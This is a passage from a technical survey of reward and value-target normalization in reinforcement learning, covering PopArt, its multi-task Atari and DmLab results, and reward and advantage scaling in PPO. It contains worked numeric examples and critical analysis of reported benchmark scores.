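ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²)

The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the statistics change. Keeping it constant gives recent targets more weight, which suits reinforcement learning because the targets change as the agent improves. The standardized target is (Y − μ′)/σ′.

If the algorithm did nothing else, the new statistics would create a problem. The prediction for every state contains μ and σ, so adjusting them for one target changes all the predictions, including those that were already accurate. PopArt prevents this by correcting the final layer at the same time:

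w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Substituting these values into the formula for the prediction gives

σ′(w′·h + b′) + μ′ = (σw·h + σb + μ − μ′) + μ′ = σ(w·h + b) + μ

which is the prediction from before the change. The result holds for every input and for any new mean and any new standard deviation other than zero. It requires only that the network end in a linear layer, and an engineer can add one to a network that doesn't. After the correction, the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step toward the standardized target.

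### One update with numbers

Suppose the last hidden layer has a single output h, which is 0.5 in state A and 1 in state B. The final layer has w = 3.3 and b = −1.2, and the statistics are μ = 10 and σ = 20, so ν = 10² + 20² = 500. The prediction is 20 × (3.3 × 0.5 − 1.2) + 10 = 19 for state A and 52 for state B.

The agent now visits state A and computes a target of 100. With β = 0.1, the new mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and the new second moment is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,450. The new standard deviation is √(1,450 − 19²) = 33. The corrected weight is (20/33) × 3.3 = 2, and the corrected bias is (20 × (−1.2) + 10 − 19)/33 = −1.

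| | Prediction before | New statistics, old final layer | New statistics, corrected final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 19 | 33.85 | 19 |
| State B | 52 | 88.3 | 52 |

Without the correction, one high target in state A would have raised the prediction for state B from 52 to 88.3, even though the agent had learned nothing new about state B.

The standardized target is (100 − 19)/33, or about 2.45, and the normalized prediction for state A is now 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step on the final layer raises w to about 2.12 and b to about −0.75. The unnormalized prediction for state A rises from 19 to about 29, toward the target of 100.

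### A limit on the size of any target

Under the old statistics, the target of 100 was 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. PopArt updates the statistics before it trains the network, so the network trains on a normalized target of only 2.45. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that updating first bounds every normalized target.

Let d = Y − μ be the distance between the new target and the old mean. The distance to the new mean is then (1 − β)d. Expanding the formula for the new variance gives

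σ′² = (1 − β)σ² + β(1 − β)d²

which is at least β(1 − β)d². Dividing the distance by the standard deviation therefore gives

|Y − μ′|/σ′ ≤ (1 − β)|d|/√(β(1 − β)d²) = √((1 − β)/β)

The limit is 3 for β = 0.1 and just under 100 for β = 0.0001. It holds for any distribution of targets, even when a target is a billion times larger than any before it. An engineer can therefore choose a learning rate before knowing how large the rewards will be. However, the limit applies only to the target, and the error also depends on the network's current prediction.

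A larger β lowers the limit on the normalized targets but can distort their distribution. With β = 0.5, all normalized targets lie between −1 and 1, but van Hasselt and colleagues found that normally distributed targets were far from normal after this normalization. They suggest keeping β small and multiplying the normalized targets by a constant. With β = 0.1 and a constant of 1/3, the targets also lie between −1 and 1, and their distribution stays roughly normal.

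"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" leaves open whether the mean and standard deviation are always the best statistics for normalizing targets. Its appendix describes an alternative that uses percentiles, so that a chosen share of the targets falls between −1 and 1. The paper also suggests starting ν, the running estimate of the targets' second moment, at a high value such as 10,000 or a million if the early targets are small and noisy. The network then learns little until the statistics have adjusted, instead of fitting the noise.

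### Why doubling the targets can quadruple an update

When a network without normalization, f(x) = w·h(x) + b, is trained by gradient descent on the squared error, the gradient is δh for the final weights and δ(w·∂h/∂θ) for a parameter θ in a lower layer, where δ is the prediction minus the target.

Doubling all the targets doubles the typical error δ and, once the network has adjusted to the new scale, the final layer's weights w. The final layer's update is proportional to δ, so it doubles. The lower layers' updates are proportional to δ times w, so they quadruple. If the targets grow by a factor of 100, the final layer's updates grow by a factor of 100 and the lower layers' by 10,000.

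When the targets grow, the final layer's weights have to grow by the same factor, so larger updates to that layer are reasonable. The lower layers don't need to change, because the final layer can produce the whole change in scale. A learning rate low enough to keep the lower layers stable makes the final layer learn more slowly than necessary.

Normalized stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leaves the targets unchanged and corrects for their scale by dividing the updates to the lower layers by σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to PopArt. If both start from the same network and use the same sequence of standard deviations, their lower layers and predictions are identical after every step. In PopArt, the error and the final layer's weights are each smaller by a factor of σ, so the updates to the lower layers,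 which are proportional to their product, are smaller by a factor of σ².

Normalized SGD does not use a mean, except perhaps to calculate σ. Its equivalence to PopArt holds for any sequence of means, because PopArt adjusts the final layer's bias to offset each change in μ. With plain gradient descent, subtracting μ therefore makes no difference to the predictions, and PopArt's effect on learning comes from dividing by σ.

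The proof doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which normalize the gradient of every parameter, including those in the final layer. With a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.0001 per step, so raising a final weight by 100 takes about a million steps. With PopArt, σ supplies the scale, so the weight can stay small. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore consider the two kinds of normalization complementary.

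### A rare target of 65,535

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the correction of the final layer separately by training a small network to convert binary numbers to their numerical values. Most inputs were random integers from 0 to 1,023, but every thousandth input was 65,535, the largest number that 16 bits can represent. They compared gradient descent without normalization, gradient descent with normalized targets but no correction of the final layer, and PopArt. They ran each method with the learning rate and β (where it had one) that gave it the lowest overall error, and repeated each test 50 times.

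Without normalization, the best learning rate was about 0.0003. A higher rate would have made the updates from the rare target too damaging, but at this rate the network learned almost nothing between rare targets. Normalization allowed a rate ten times higher, and the network learned faster. Without the correction, however, the error stayed high after each rare target because the change in statistics also changed the predictions for the small numbers. PopArt used the same higher rate and performed much better than both other methods. RMSProp, the adaptive optimizer, did about as badly as plain gradient descent.

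The correction helped because it let the statistics change quickly. The best β was 0.0001 without it and about 0.32 with PopArt. A β of 0.32 limits normalized targets to about 1.5, but it also makes σ jump from roughly 300 to 30,000 when the rare target arrives, and σ then needs about 25 samples to recover. Such a jump would ruin every prediction if the final layer didn't compensate for it.

The test is small, with three hidden layers of ten units and only 5,000 samples per run. It also suits PopArt, because the rare target is an accurate value that the network should learn. If that target were a faulty sensor reading, PopArt would limit the damage from that one update, but the network would still learn the wrong value.

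### The 57-game test

The larger experiment used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). They showed that the maximum in DQN's target tends to select actions whose values are overestimated by chance. Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the next action a* with the highest value in the current network and taking that action's value from an older copy of the network. Its target is r + γQ_old(s′, a*).

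Van Hasselt and colleagues compared three versions of Double DQN on 57 Atari games: one with clipping, one that clipped neither the rewards nor the TD errors, and one that replaced clipping with PopArt. Each game had its own network, trained on 200 million frames, so the experiment tested whether one learning rate could work for every game. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues tested whether one network could learn all the games, using separate statistics for each.

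"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" (van Hasselt et al., 2016) reports the median gradient norm during training for each Atari game. Without clipping, the medians for 95 percent of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so a learning rate that suited one game could be a million times too high for another. With clipping, they spanned almost four orders of magnitude. Clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive, which probably accounts for much of the remaining spread. With PopArt, the range was less than two orders of magnitude, from about 1 to 20.

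The best agent from each game then played 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. With random play scored as 0 and a human player as 100, PopArt's median advantage was 0.4 percent and its mean advantage was 34 percent. The scores for the clipped agent came from an earlier paper.

These averages hide very large differences in both directions, as the raw scores of some games show.

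| Game | Random play | Human | Clipping | PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,412 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Atlantis | 12,850 | 29,028 | 106,056 | 340,076 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
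| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 4,756 | 7,492 | 483 |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 5,809 | 775 |

The count of 32 includes a tie on Montezuma's Revenge, where both agents scored zero, so PopArt won 31 games and lost 25. The median difference comes from Pitfall, where both agents finished with negative scores, so a median close to zero doesn't mean the two methods usually performed alike.

The reported mean of +34 percent is even less informative. Gopher and Atlantis contribute gains of about 1,920 and 1,450 percent, and without them the mean over the other 55 games would be about −26 percent. The mean also depends on how Video Pinball is normalized. The published random and human scores for that game differ by only 1,411 points, so PopArt's result there is a loss of about 18,000 percent, which would bring the overall mean to about −256 percent. The reported mean matches the published scores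 only if the random score in Video Pinball is taken as zero.

The experiment therefore supports van Hasselt and colleagues' hypothesis that PopArt can replace clipping without lowering overall performance, but it doesn't show that PopArt generally scores higher.

### The same reward with a different fit

PopArt keeps the original goal, which clipping does not. Rewards enter the target in their original units, and the algorithm converts the network's output back to those units before it forms the next target:

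Y = r + γ(σg(s′, a*) + μ)

Here g is the normalized prediction of the older network copy. Since σ is positive and the same for every action, the action with the highest normalized value also has the highest value in points. Random exploration doesn't depend on the scale of the values either. The algorithm therefore optimizes the expected discounted score, whatever the statistics are.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can favour longer or shorter episodes. PopArt instead subtracts the mean of the targets, μ, which doesn't have this effect because it adds μ back to a prediction before using it in the next target. When an episode ends, the target is the last reward.

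PopArt preserves the ratios between rewards within a game. A 1,600-point ghost still counts for 160 times as much as a pellet, and the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts. For the same reason, if a designer sums several reward components and uses PopArt to normalize only the total, the largest component stays as dominant as before.

### Why some scores fell

In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned from unclipped rewards but scored lower than the agent trained on clipped rewards. The PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This strategy was safer and scored 8,339 points over a whole game, compared with 4,870 for the PopArt agent.

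Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the agents' short horizon is part of the reason. Atari agents typically make 15 decisions per second, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 12 seconds away counts for about 16 percent of its value and one 30 seconds away for about 1 percent. But every point counts equally toward the final score. Castro notes that this mismatch between training and evaluation is standard in Atari research.

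Clipping can compensate for the short horizon, as a simplified game shows. Suppose a player can either take 1,000 points at once and then lose, or earn 100 points every two seconds for five minutes. The slower strategy earns 15,000 points in total, but its discounted return is only about 384, so an agent trained on the real rewards takes the 1,000 points. After clipping, the discounted return is 1 for the quick strategy and about 3.84 for the slower one, so the agent chooses the strategy with the higher total, even though the clipped rewards don't match the game's scores.

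If this explanation is right, a longer horizon would fix the problem in Time Pilot, and clipping succeeded there by luck. Van Hasselt and colleagues based the explanation on watching the agents play and reported no run with a higher discount factor to test it.

A short horizon is a less convincing explanation for Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command, where the PopArt agent scored below random play. An agent that optimizes the unclipped score over too short a horizon should still usually beat random play. It seems more likely that the agent failed to learn these games, perhaps because the settings, which van Hasselt and colleagues had only roughly tuned, did not suit them.

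## Separate statistics for each task, 2018–2019

In the 2016 experiment, each Atari game had its own network, so PopArt had to handle only one scale of returns at a time. Hessel and colleagues extended it in 2018 to a single network that learns all 57 games. A single mean and standard deviation are not enough here, because dividing every game's returns by the same number leaves their relative scales unchanged.

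### What pooled statistics leave unequal

Suppose an agent plays two games equally often. Returns in game A have a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500, while returns in game B have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The pooled mean is 1,005 and the pooled standard deviation is about 1,056, mostly because the two means are so far apart. An action in game A that earns 500 points more than expected gets a normalized advantage of 0.47, while an action in game B that earns 5 points more than expected gets 0.005. Both actions are one standard deviation better than expected within their own game, but the first gets an advantage 100 times as large.

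The value function has the same problem. In pooled units, the returns of game B have a mean of −0.94 and a spread of only 0.005. A network that outputs −0.94 for every state in game B, good or bad, has almost no error left to learn from.

The pooled mean can also cause problems when an algorithm standardizes advantages across tasks. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) point out that if one task has much higher returns than another, subtracting the pooled mean can make the second task's advantages negative even for good actions. This shift acts like a baseline, so it largely cancels in the expected update, but not in the finite samples the agent learns from. In their experiments, agents needed less data when the algorithm normalized each task's advantages separately.

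### One policy and 57 value outputs

Hessel and colleagues started from the agent of *IMPALA* (2018). Many copies of this agent, called actors, play different tasks in parallel and send short stretches of play, called rollouts, to a single learner that trains one network. Hessel and colleagues gave the network a separate value output for each task, with its own statistics:

vᵢ(s) = σᵢnᵢ(s) + μᵢ

Here nᵢ(s) is the normalized prediction for task i. The policy, by contrast, has one set of outputs for all tasks and never receives the task's label. The learner uses the label only to choose the value output and statistics for that task. The agent needs value predictions only during training, so it can play without labels afterward, but it has to recognize each task from what it observes.

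For a rollout from task i, the two updates are proportional to

value: ((G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ(s)) ∇nᵢ(s)

policy: ((G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ(s)) ∇ log π(a|s)

The learner estimates the return G slightly differently in the two updates. Both estimates correct for any change in the policy during the short delay between an actor's play and the learner's update.

### One rollout with numbers

An actor plays 20 steps of game A and sends them to the learner with the game's label. At one of these steps, the normalized prediction is 0.2, so the predicted return is 500 × 0.2 + 2,000 = 2,100. The estimated return is 2,600, which is 1.2 in normalized units, so the error is 1.0. The learner moves game A's value output toward 1.2 and multiplies the policy gradient for the chosen action by the error, 1.0.

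Suppose a rollout from game B has a predicted return of 10 and an estimated return of 15. After scaling, the error is again 1.0, although it was 500 points in the previous example and is only 5 here. This time the learner changes only game B's value output, but rollouts from both games change the policy and the layers below it.

After these updates, the learner adjusts the statistics of the game it has just trained on, using the average target in the rollout and β = 0.0003. If the average in game A is 2,600, μ rises from 2,000 to 2,000.18 and σ from 500 to 500.03. PopArt then corrects the final layer to keep the predictions unchanged. Although each step is small, the statistics can follow changes in the agent's skill because they mostly reflect the last 3,300 or so rollouts, about 0.13 percent of the experience the agent collects in each game.

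The 2016 version updated the statistics before training the network, which limited the size of every normalized target. Hessel and colleagues reversed the order, which removed that limit. This could matter in a game where the agent goes a long time without a reward, because the standard deviation shrinks toward its floor of 0.0001. At the floor, a first return of 1 produces a normalized target of 10,000, whereas the original order with the same β would have kept the target below 58. Hessel and colleagues found the original order unnecessary in practice, perhaps because their Atari agents also limited the length of the gradient.

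### Results on Atari-57 and DmLab-30

Atari-57 consists of 57 Atari games. DmLab-30 consists of 30 tasks in first-person 3D environments, including navigation, memory and laser tag. The table gives the median human-normalized score for Atari and the mean score for DmLab. Hessel and colleagues capped each DmLab task's score at 100 percent before averaging.

| Benchmark | Evaluation | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
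|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-57, clipped rewards | Random starts | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari-57, clipped rewards | Human starts | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Atari-57, original rewards | Random starts | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Atari-57, original rewards | Human starts | 1.0% | 93.7% |
| DmLab-30 | Training levels | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DmLab-30 | Test levels | 58.4% | 72.8% |

(The paper's text gives 101 percent for the agent with original rewards, where its table gives 107.0.)

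PopArt helped most with the original, unclipped rewards, where the baseline learned nothing on at least half the games. With PopArt, training without clipping worked almost as well as training with it. PopArt also nearly doubled the median when rewards were clipped, which fits the earlier point that clipping equalizes the size of rewards but not how often they arrive.

The DmLab result is further evidence that PopArt does more than control very large rewards, because those agents trained on rewards that a squashing function had already limited to between −0.3 and 5. However, the small gap between training and test scores is weak evidence of generalization, since only two of the 30 tasks had separate test versions.

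All these results depend on population-based training, a search that trains several copies of an agent with different settings and periodically replaces weak copies with altered versions of strong ones. Hessel and colleagues used 24 copies for Atari and 8 for DmLab. They plotted progress against the experience of a single copy, so the full search used many times more experience than the plots show. The baselines were tuned with the same search, so the comparison is fair. On DmLab, they ran the whole search three times for each agent, and PopArt did better than the baselines each time. Increasing the DmLab population to 24 made little difference to the final scores.

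### Separate outputs without normalization

Giving each game its own value output adds parameters, which might have produced the gain. To check this, Hessel and colleagues trained a control agent with separate value outputs but no normalization. It did slightly worse than the ordinary IMPALA agent, both with and without clipping, so the extra parameters can't explain PopArt's advantage. They did not include an agent with PopArt and pooled statistics in this comparison, so their case against pooling rests on the algebra.

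Separate value outputs can be useful on their own when the value function can't otherwise tell environments apart. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common environments that look identical. The better action earns 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 in the easy environment and 0 in the hard one. As the agent learns to prefer the better action, a shared value prediction approaches the average of 0.6. The worse action then has an advantage of +0.3 in the easy environment, and the better action has an advantage of −0.4 in the hard one, so both advantages have the wrong sign. The errors cancel in the expected update, but individual updates still push the policy the wrong way, which can slow learning considerably.

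Liu and colleagues tested separate value outputs on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They trained an agent on 200 levels of each game, with one value output per level, while the policy received no level label. Compared with a single shared output, this raised the average normalized return by 40.8 percent on unseen levels and 24.2 percent on the training levels. Adding PopArt reduced these gains to 33.3 and 10.0 percent.

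The difference on unseen levels is not convincing evidence against PopArt, because the standard deviations of both results exceed 40 percentage points and PopArt scored higher in seven games and lower in eight. The drop on the training levels is stronger evidence. Levels of one game have comparable reward scales, so PopArt had little imbalance to correct, and its moving statistics may have done some harm. The Atari control probably gave the opposite result because Atari games look so different that a network with a single value output can identify the game from the screen, so separate outputs add little.

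### Statistics that follow the score

In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the statistics changed by orders of magnitude during training and tracked the agent's score per episode, including temporary collapses in Q*bert. If σ grows from 10 to 1,000 as the agent improves, each point counts for a hundredth as much in the update as it did at the start. When the agent's score collapses, σ falls and each point counts for more, so the game keeps its influence while the agent relearns it.

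### A weight of 1/σᵢ in the shared policy

Substituting nᵢ(s) = (vᵢ(s) − μᵢ)/σᵢ into the policy update gives

((G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ(s)) ∇ log π(a|s) = (1/σᵢ)(G − vᵢ(s)) ∇ log π(a|s)

The mean cancels, leaving the ordinary policy update divided by σᵢ. Each task's effective weight is therefore 1/σᵢ times how often the agent practises it. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) accordingly classes the method as a form of loss weighting.

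The 2016 method used σ only to fit the value function, but in the 2018 method σᵢ also sets how much each task counts in training the shared policy. If the agent lacks the capacity for every task or can't tell some of them apart, these weights, which change during training, help determine which tasks it does worse on.

Dividing by σᵢ doesn't make the policy updates exactly equal in size. σᵢ measures how much the targets vary across all the states the agent visits, but the update depends on the variation that the value function fails to predict. Suppose two games both have σ = 100, but the value function explains 99 percent of the variance in one and 50 percent in the other. The remaining errors have standard deviations of 10 and 71, so the typical normalized advantages are 0.10 and 0.71. The less predictable game has about seven times as much influence, although much of that may be noise.

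Lv and colleagues use one scale for each type of task in their language-model training, and they avoid a similar mismatch by basing it on how much rewards vary between answers to the same prompt. They compute the variance of the rewards within each prompt, average it over the task's prompts, and take the square root. Pooling all of a task's rewards would also count differences in difficulty between prompts, which produce no gradient. If a model always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, the pooled standard deviation is 0.5 even though rewards don't vary within any prompt.

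### When equal influence is the right aim

Equal influence makes sense when the tasks matter equally and their units are arbitrary, as in a benchmark of unrelated games, but it is a poor choice when the units already express importance. Suppose a company trains one agent on two jobs and rewards it in dollars. If the returns vary by $1,000 in one job and $10 in the other, PopArt makes a dollar in the second job count 100 times as much as a dollar in the first. An agent with limited capacity could then give up a lot of money in the first job to do the second slightly better. The designer can prevent this by weighting each task's normalized update or by changing how often the agent practises each task.

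PopArt keeps a noisy task from overwhelming the others, but the agent may still learn that task slowly. If luck gives the task's returns a standard deviation of 50 and a good action adds 1 point, normalization reduces the noise to about 1 and the benefit to 0.02. The noise is then no larger than the normalized returns of other tasks, but it is still 50 times as large as the benefit, so the agent needs a lot of data to detect that benefit.

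Because σᵢ falls as a task's returns vary less, a nearly solved task can keep a full share of the updates after the agent has little left to gain from it. This may help the agent perfect a skill, but it also uses updates that could go to another task.

Corrado and colleagues argue that the agent should instead spend more time on the tasks it is furthest from solving. For each task, they measure the gap between the agent's return and a target return, scaled so that random play has a gap of 1 and the target has a gap of 0. Their method moves the probability of practising task i toward a value proportional to exp(ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is the task's gap and η controls how strongly the agent concentrates on the tasks with the largest gaps. The method complements per-task normalization, which they applied to it and to all the alternatives.

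Corrado and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robots, and it was the only one that learned to control both of the hardest, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. It devoted 40 to 70 percent of the practice to Ant for the first 50 million steps, while the alternatives devoted about 30 percent or less and made no progress on it. They also tried sampling the tasks equally and applying the same weights to the updates, which was less efficient. Giving a task's updates more weight doesn't give the agent more experience of that task.

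### How the median rewards breadth

The choice of summary score also affects how well giving tasks equal influence appears to work. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) lists a PopArt agent's score on every Atari game, using data from Hessel and colleagues. The agent beat the human player in 30 of the 57 games. Its scores ranged from 6,086 percent in Atlantis to zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture.

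These scores have a mean of about 406 percent, and Atlantis alone contributes 107 percentage points of that. The median is about 118 percent, slightly above the 110.7 in the main results, presumably because the scores come from a separate evaluation. If each score is capped at 100 percent, the mean is 65 percent. The same agent therefore appears about four times as good as a human by the mean, slightly better than a human by the median, and well below human level by the capped mean.

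An agent needs to reach a decent level in many games to get a high median score, and extreme success in a few games can't raise the median. The original IMPALA agent had an uncapped mean of 176.9 percent, well above human level, but a median of 59.7 percent. PopArt is designed to spread learning across tasks, so the median suits it. The population search also favoured breadth, because it selected copies of the agent by their mean capped score.

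However, the median doesn't reflect how badly an agent plays the games below the middle one. In the scores that Song and colleagues list, the middle game is Pong, and the agent could have scored zero in all 28 games below it without changing the median. A median above 100 percent therefore doesn't show that an agent plays most of those lower games even passably.

### Per-task PopArt since 2019

Song and colleagues combined per-task PopArt with V-MPO, a different algorithm for updating the policy. They trained the agent on Atari-57 with 24 sets of fixed settings and no population search, and every run beat the best run of the earlier PopArt agent. These results show that per-task PopArt can work without that search, but they don't measure PopArt's contribution, since every run used it and the new agent also had a larger network. Song and colleagues also raised the floor on σ to 0.01, which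 reduces the largest possible weight from 10,000 to 100, and kept reward clipping for multi-task Atari.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared agents with and without PopArt on a single task, the simple game Catch, with rewards multiplied by different constants. It found that PopArt handled large rewards much better than small ones.

| Reward multiplier | Score without PopArt | Score with PopArt |
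|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Each score summarizes 12 runs. PopArt restored learning when the rewards were a thousand times too large, but neither agent did much better than random play when they were a thousand times too small. In principle, PopArt should handle both cases. The failure could be due to a floor on σ, or to statistics that start too high and fall too slowly. In a multi-task agent, either problem would leave a task with tiny rewards underweighted.

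Researchers still treat PopArt as a standard remedy for mismatched reward scales, but some recent multi-task agents use simpler ones. *ARROW* (2026) lists PopArt among the usual options but uses a fixed reward multiplier for each Atari game, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing, based on the scores of agents trained on single games. The multipliers make comparisons easier to interpret, and the learner doesn't need task labels during training, as it would with per-task PopArt. However, this method requires training the single-game agents first, and a fixed multiplier can't adapt as the agent improves.

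Nauman and colleagues kept the scale adaptive but replaced the standard deviation with a running maximum. Their agent divides each task's rewards by a number proportional to the largest absolute return so far in that task. This keeps returns within fixed limits, which the value function requires because it predicts a distribution over a bounded range. Because the maximum never falls, a task doesn't gain weight when its returns stop varying, as it can under PopArt. However, a single unusually large return can reduce a task's weight for the rest of training.

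## Rescaling rewards, errors and advantages, 2017–2025

PopArt rescales the value function's targets. An engineer can also divide the rewards, TD errors, advantages or gradients by a scale factor σ, and each choice leaves different things unchanged.

| Quantity divided by σ | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Returns, value predictions, TD errors and advantages | The ranking of policies within one task, if σ is constant |
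| Value target (PopArt) | The numbers the network fits | Rewards and final predictions, in their original units |
| TD error | The size of the value function's update | The units of the predictions, and the values at which the expected error is zero |
| Advantage | The size of the policy's update | The rewards and the training of the value function |
| Gradient | The length of the step | Rewards, predictions, errors and advantages |

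Schaul and colleagues note that many of these choices are equivalent in a simple agent that minimizes squared error with plain gradient descent. The choices have different effects if the agent limits its gradients, uses an adaptive optimizer, or replays experiences with large errors more often.

### Standardized advantages in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. It collects a batch of experience, splits it into minibatches and trains on each several times. To keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, PPO tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. If the ratio rises too far for an action with a positive advantage, or falls too far for one with a negative advantage, that action stops contributing to the gradient.

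Most implementations also standardize the advantages within each minibatch:

Ã = (A − Ā)/σ_A

Here Ā and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the minibatch's advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages can make the policy update too large, and very small ones can make it vanish.

The subtraction acts like a baseline, so it has little effect on the expected update. In a single minibatch, however, it can change an advantage's sign, and PPO's limit on the probability ratio depends on that sign. The division scales the contribution of every action in the minibatch by the same number, which changes the size of the policy update relative to other minibatches and to any bonus for random actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the noisy statistics of small minibatches as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

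### A batch with two scales

Standardizing advantages with statistics pooled across tasks preserves the ratio between the tasks' scales, as it does for returns. If half the advantages in a batch are ±100 from one task and half are ±1 from another, their standard deviation is about 70.7. Standardizing the whole batch gives about ±1.41 and ±0.014, which is still a ratio of 100 to 1. Standardizing each task separately would make all the advantages ±1.

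Pooled statistics can also make a task's influence vary between minibatches. Suppose the first task supplies 1 percent of the experience and each minibatch holds 64 actions. About half the minibatches then contain nothing from the first task, and the second task's advantages stay at ±1. If a minibatch contains a single advantage of +100, the mean rises to about 1.6 and the standard deviation to about 12.4. After normalization, the second task's good actions have an advantage of −0.05 and its bad actions −0.21, which shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 0.16.

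Separate statistics can help even when the reward is the same throughout. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents played against a mixture of simple learners and agents like themselves. The researchers found that it helped to subtract a separate mean advantage for each type of opponent.

### Dividing rewards by the spread of returns

Many PPO implementations rescale rewards before computing advantages. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes the method in OpenAI's published code. At each step, the algorithm updates a rolling discounted sum of the rewards so far, F ← γF + r, and divides the new reward by the running standard deviation of F. This sum stands in for the return, which depends on rewards the agent hasn't received yet.

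If the rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 10 and γ is 0.99, F has a standard deviation of about 71. Scaling reduces the standard deviation of the rewards to about 0.14 and that of the returns to about 1. The algorithm doesn't subtract the mean, a step that can favour longer or shorter episodes.

Apart from gradual drift in its statistics, this method divides every reward in a task by the same positive number, which preserves the best policy. But the code then clips the scaled rewards, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10, which can change which policy is best. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives less than once in about 5,000 steps, with zeros in between, exceeds 10 after scaling, so clipping reduces it.

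Engstrom and colleagues tested reward scaling together with three other implementation details: a limit on changes to the value function, a special initialization of the network and a falling learning rate. They trained simulated Humanoid and Walker2d robots with all 16 combinations, using five random seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling, the special initialization and the falling learning rate.

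*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on the Humanoid, Walker and Hopper robots, but that dividing by a constant worked just as well as using adaptive statistics. An engineer can tune that constant for one task, but an agent that learns many tasks would need a different constant for each.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) uses the common combination of reward scaling and advantage standardization. Standardizing the advantages cancels a constant reward multiplier out of the policy update once the value function has adjusted, so reward scaling must then help mainly by making the value function easier to train. The measurements in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* fit this explanation, because scaling the rewards changed the distribution of the standardized advantages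 early in training. The researchers suggest that large unscaled rewards had outweighed the value function's predictions in the advantage estimates.

The largest study of these details also found that the scale of the value function mattered more than the scale of the advantages. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They sampled related settings at random and compared the 95th percentile of the scores for each option, roughly the best score an engineer could expect from trying 20 configurations. Standardizing the advantages in each minibatch made little difference. Normalizing the value function was crucial for HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly for Hopper and Ant, but it significantly hurt Walker2d. The researchers suspect that normalization changes how fast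 the value function learns, but they didn't establish the cause.

Reward scaling doesn't always help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports similar training curves with and without it when training language models with PPO. These studies don't show how well either method handles competition between tasks. Each simulated robot had its own agent, and when there is only one reward, Adam already cancels most of the effect of multiplying it by a constant.

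### A scale for TD errors

In 2021, Schaul and colleagues proposed return-based scaling, which divides each TD error by

σ = √(V[R] + V[γ]E[G²])

where V is the variance, E is the mean, R is the reward and G is the return. They chose the TD error because it is the earliest point in the calculation at which an engineer can apply a scale without changing the units of the value function. They wanted σ to approximate the spread of TD errors early in training, but to depend only on the task's rewards, returns and discounts.

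The derivation starts by splitting the TD error into a reward, a change in value and a fraction of the current value:

δ = R + γv′ − v = R + γ(v′ − v) − (1 − γ)v

Here v and v′ are the predictions for the current and next states. The discount γ counts as a random variable because it is constant during an episode but falls to 0 at the last step. If the three parts are independent, their variances add:

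V[δ] ≈ V[R] + V[γ(v′ − v)] + V[(1 − γ)v]

For independent X and Y, V[XY] = E[X]²V[Y] + V[X]E[Y²]. Writing γ̄ for the mean discount and applying this rule to both products gives

V[δ] ≈ V[R] + γ̄²V[v′ − v] + V[γ]E[(v′ − v)²] + (1 − γ̄)²V[v] + V[γ]E[v²]

Schaul and colleagues then replace the values with returns, on the assumption that the two have similar scales early in learning. The change in the return over one step is (1 − γ)G′ − R, and similar independence assumptions break its variance into the same kinds of terms. Collecting the terms and dropping their coefficients, which lie between 1 and 3, leaves

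V[δ] ≈ V[R] + (1 − γ̄)²V[G] + V[γ]E[G²]

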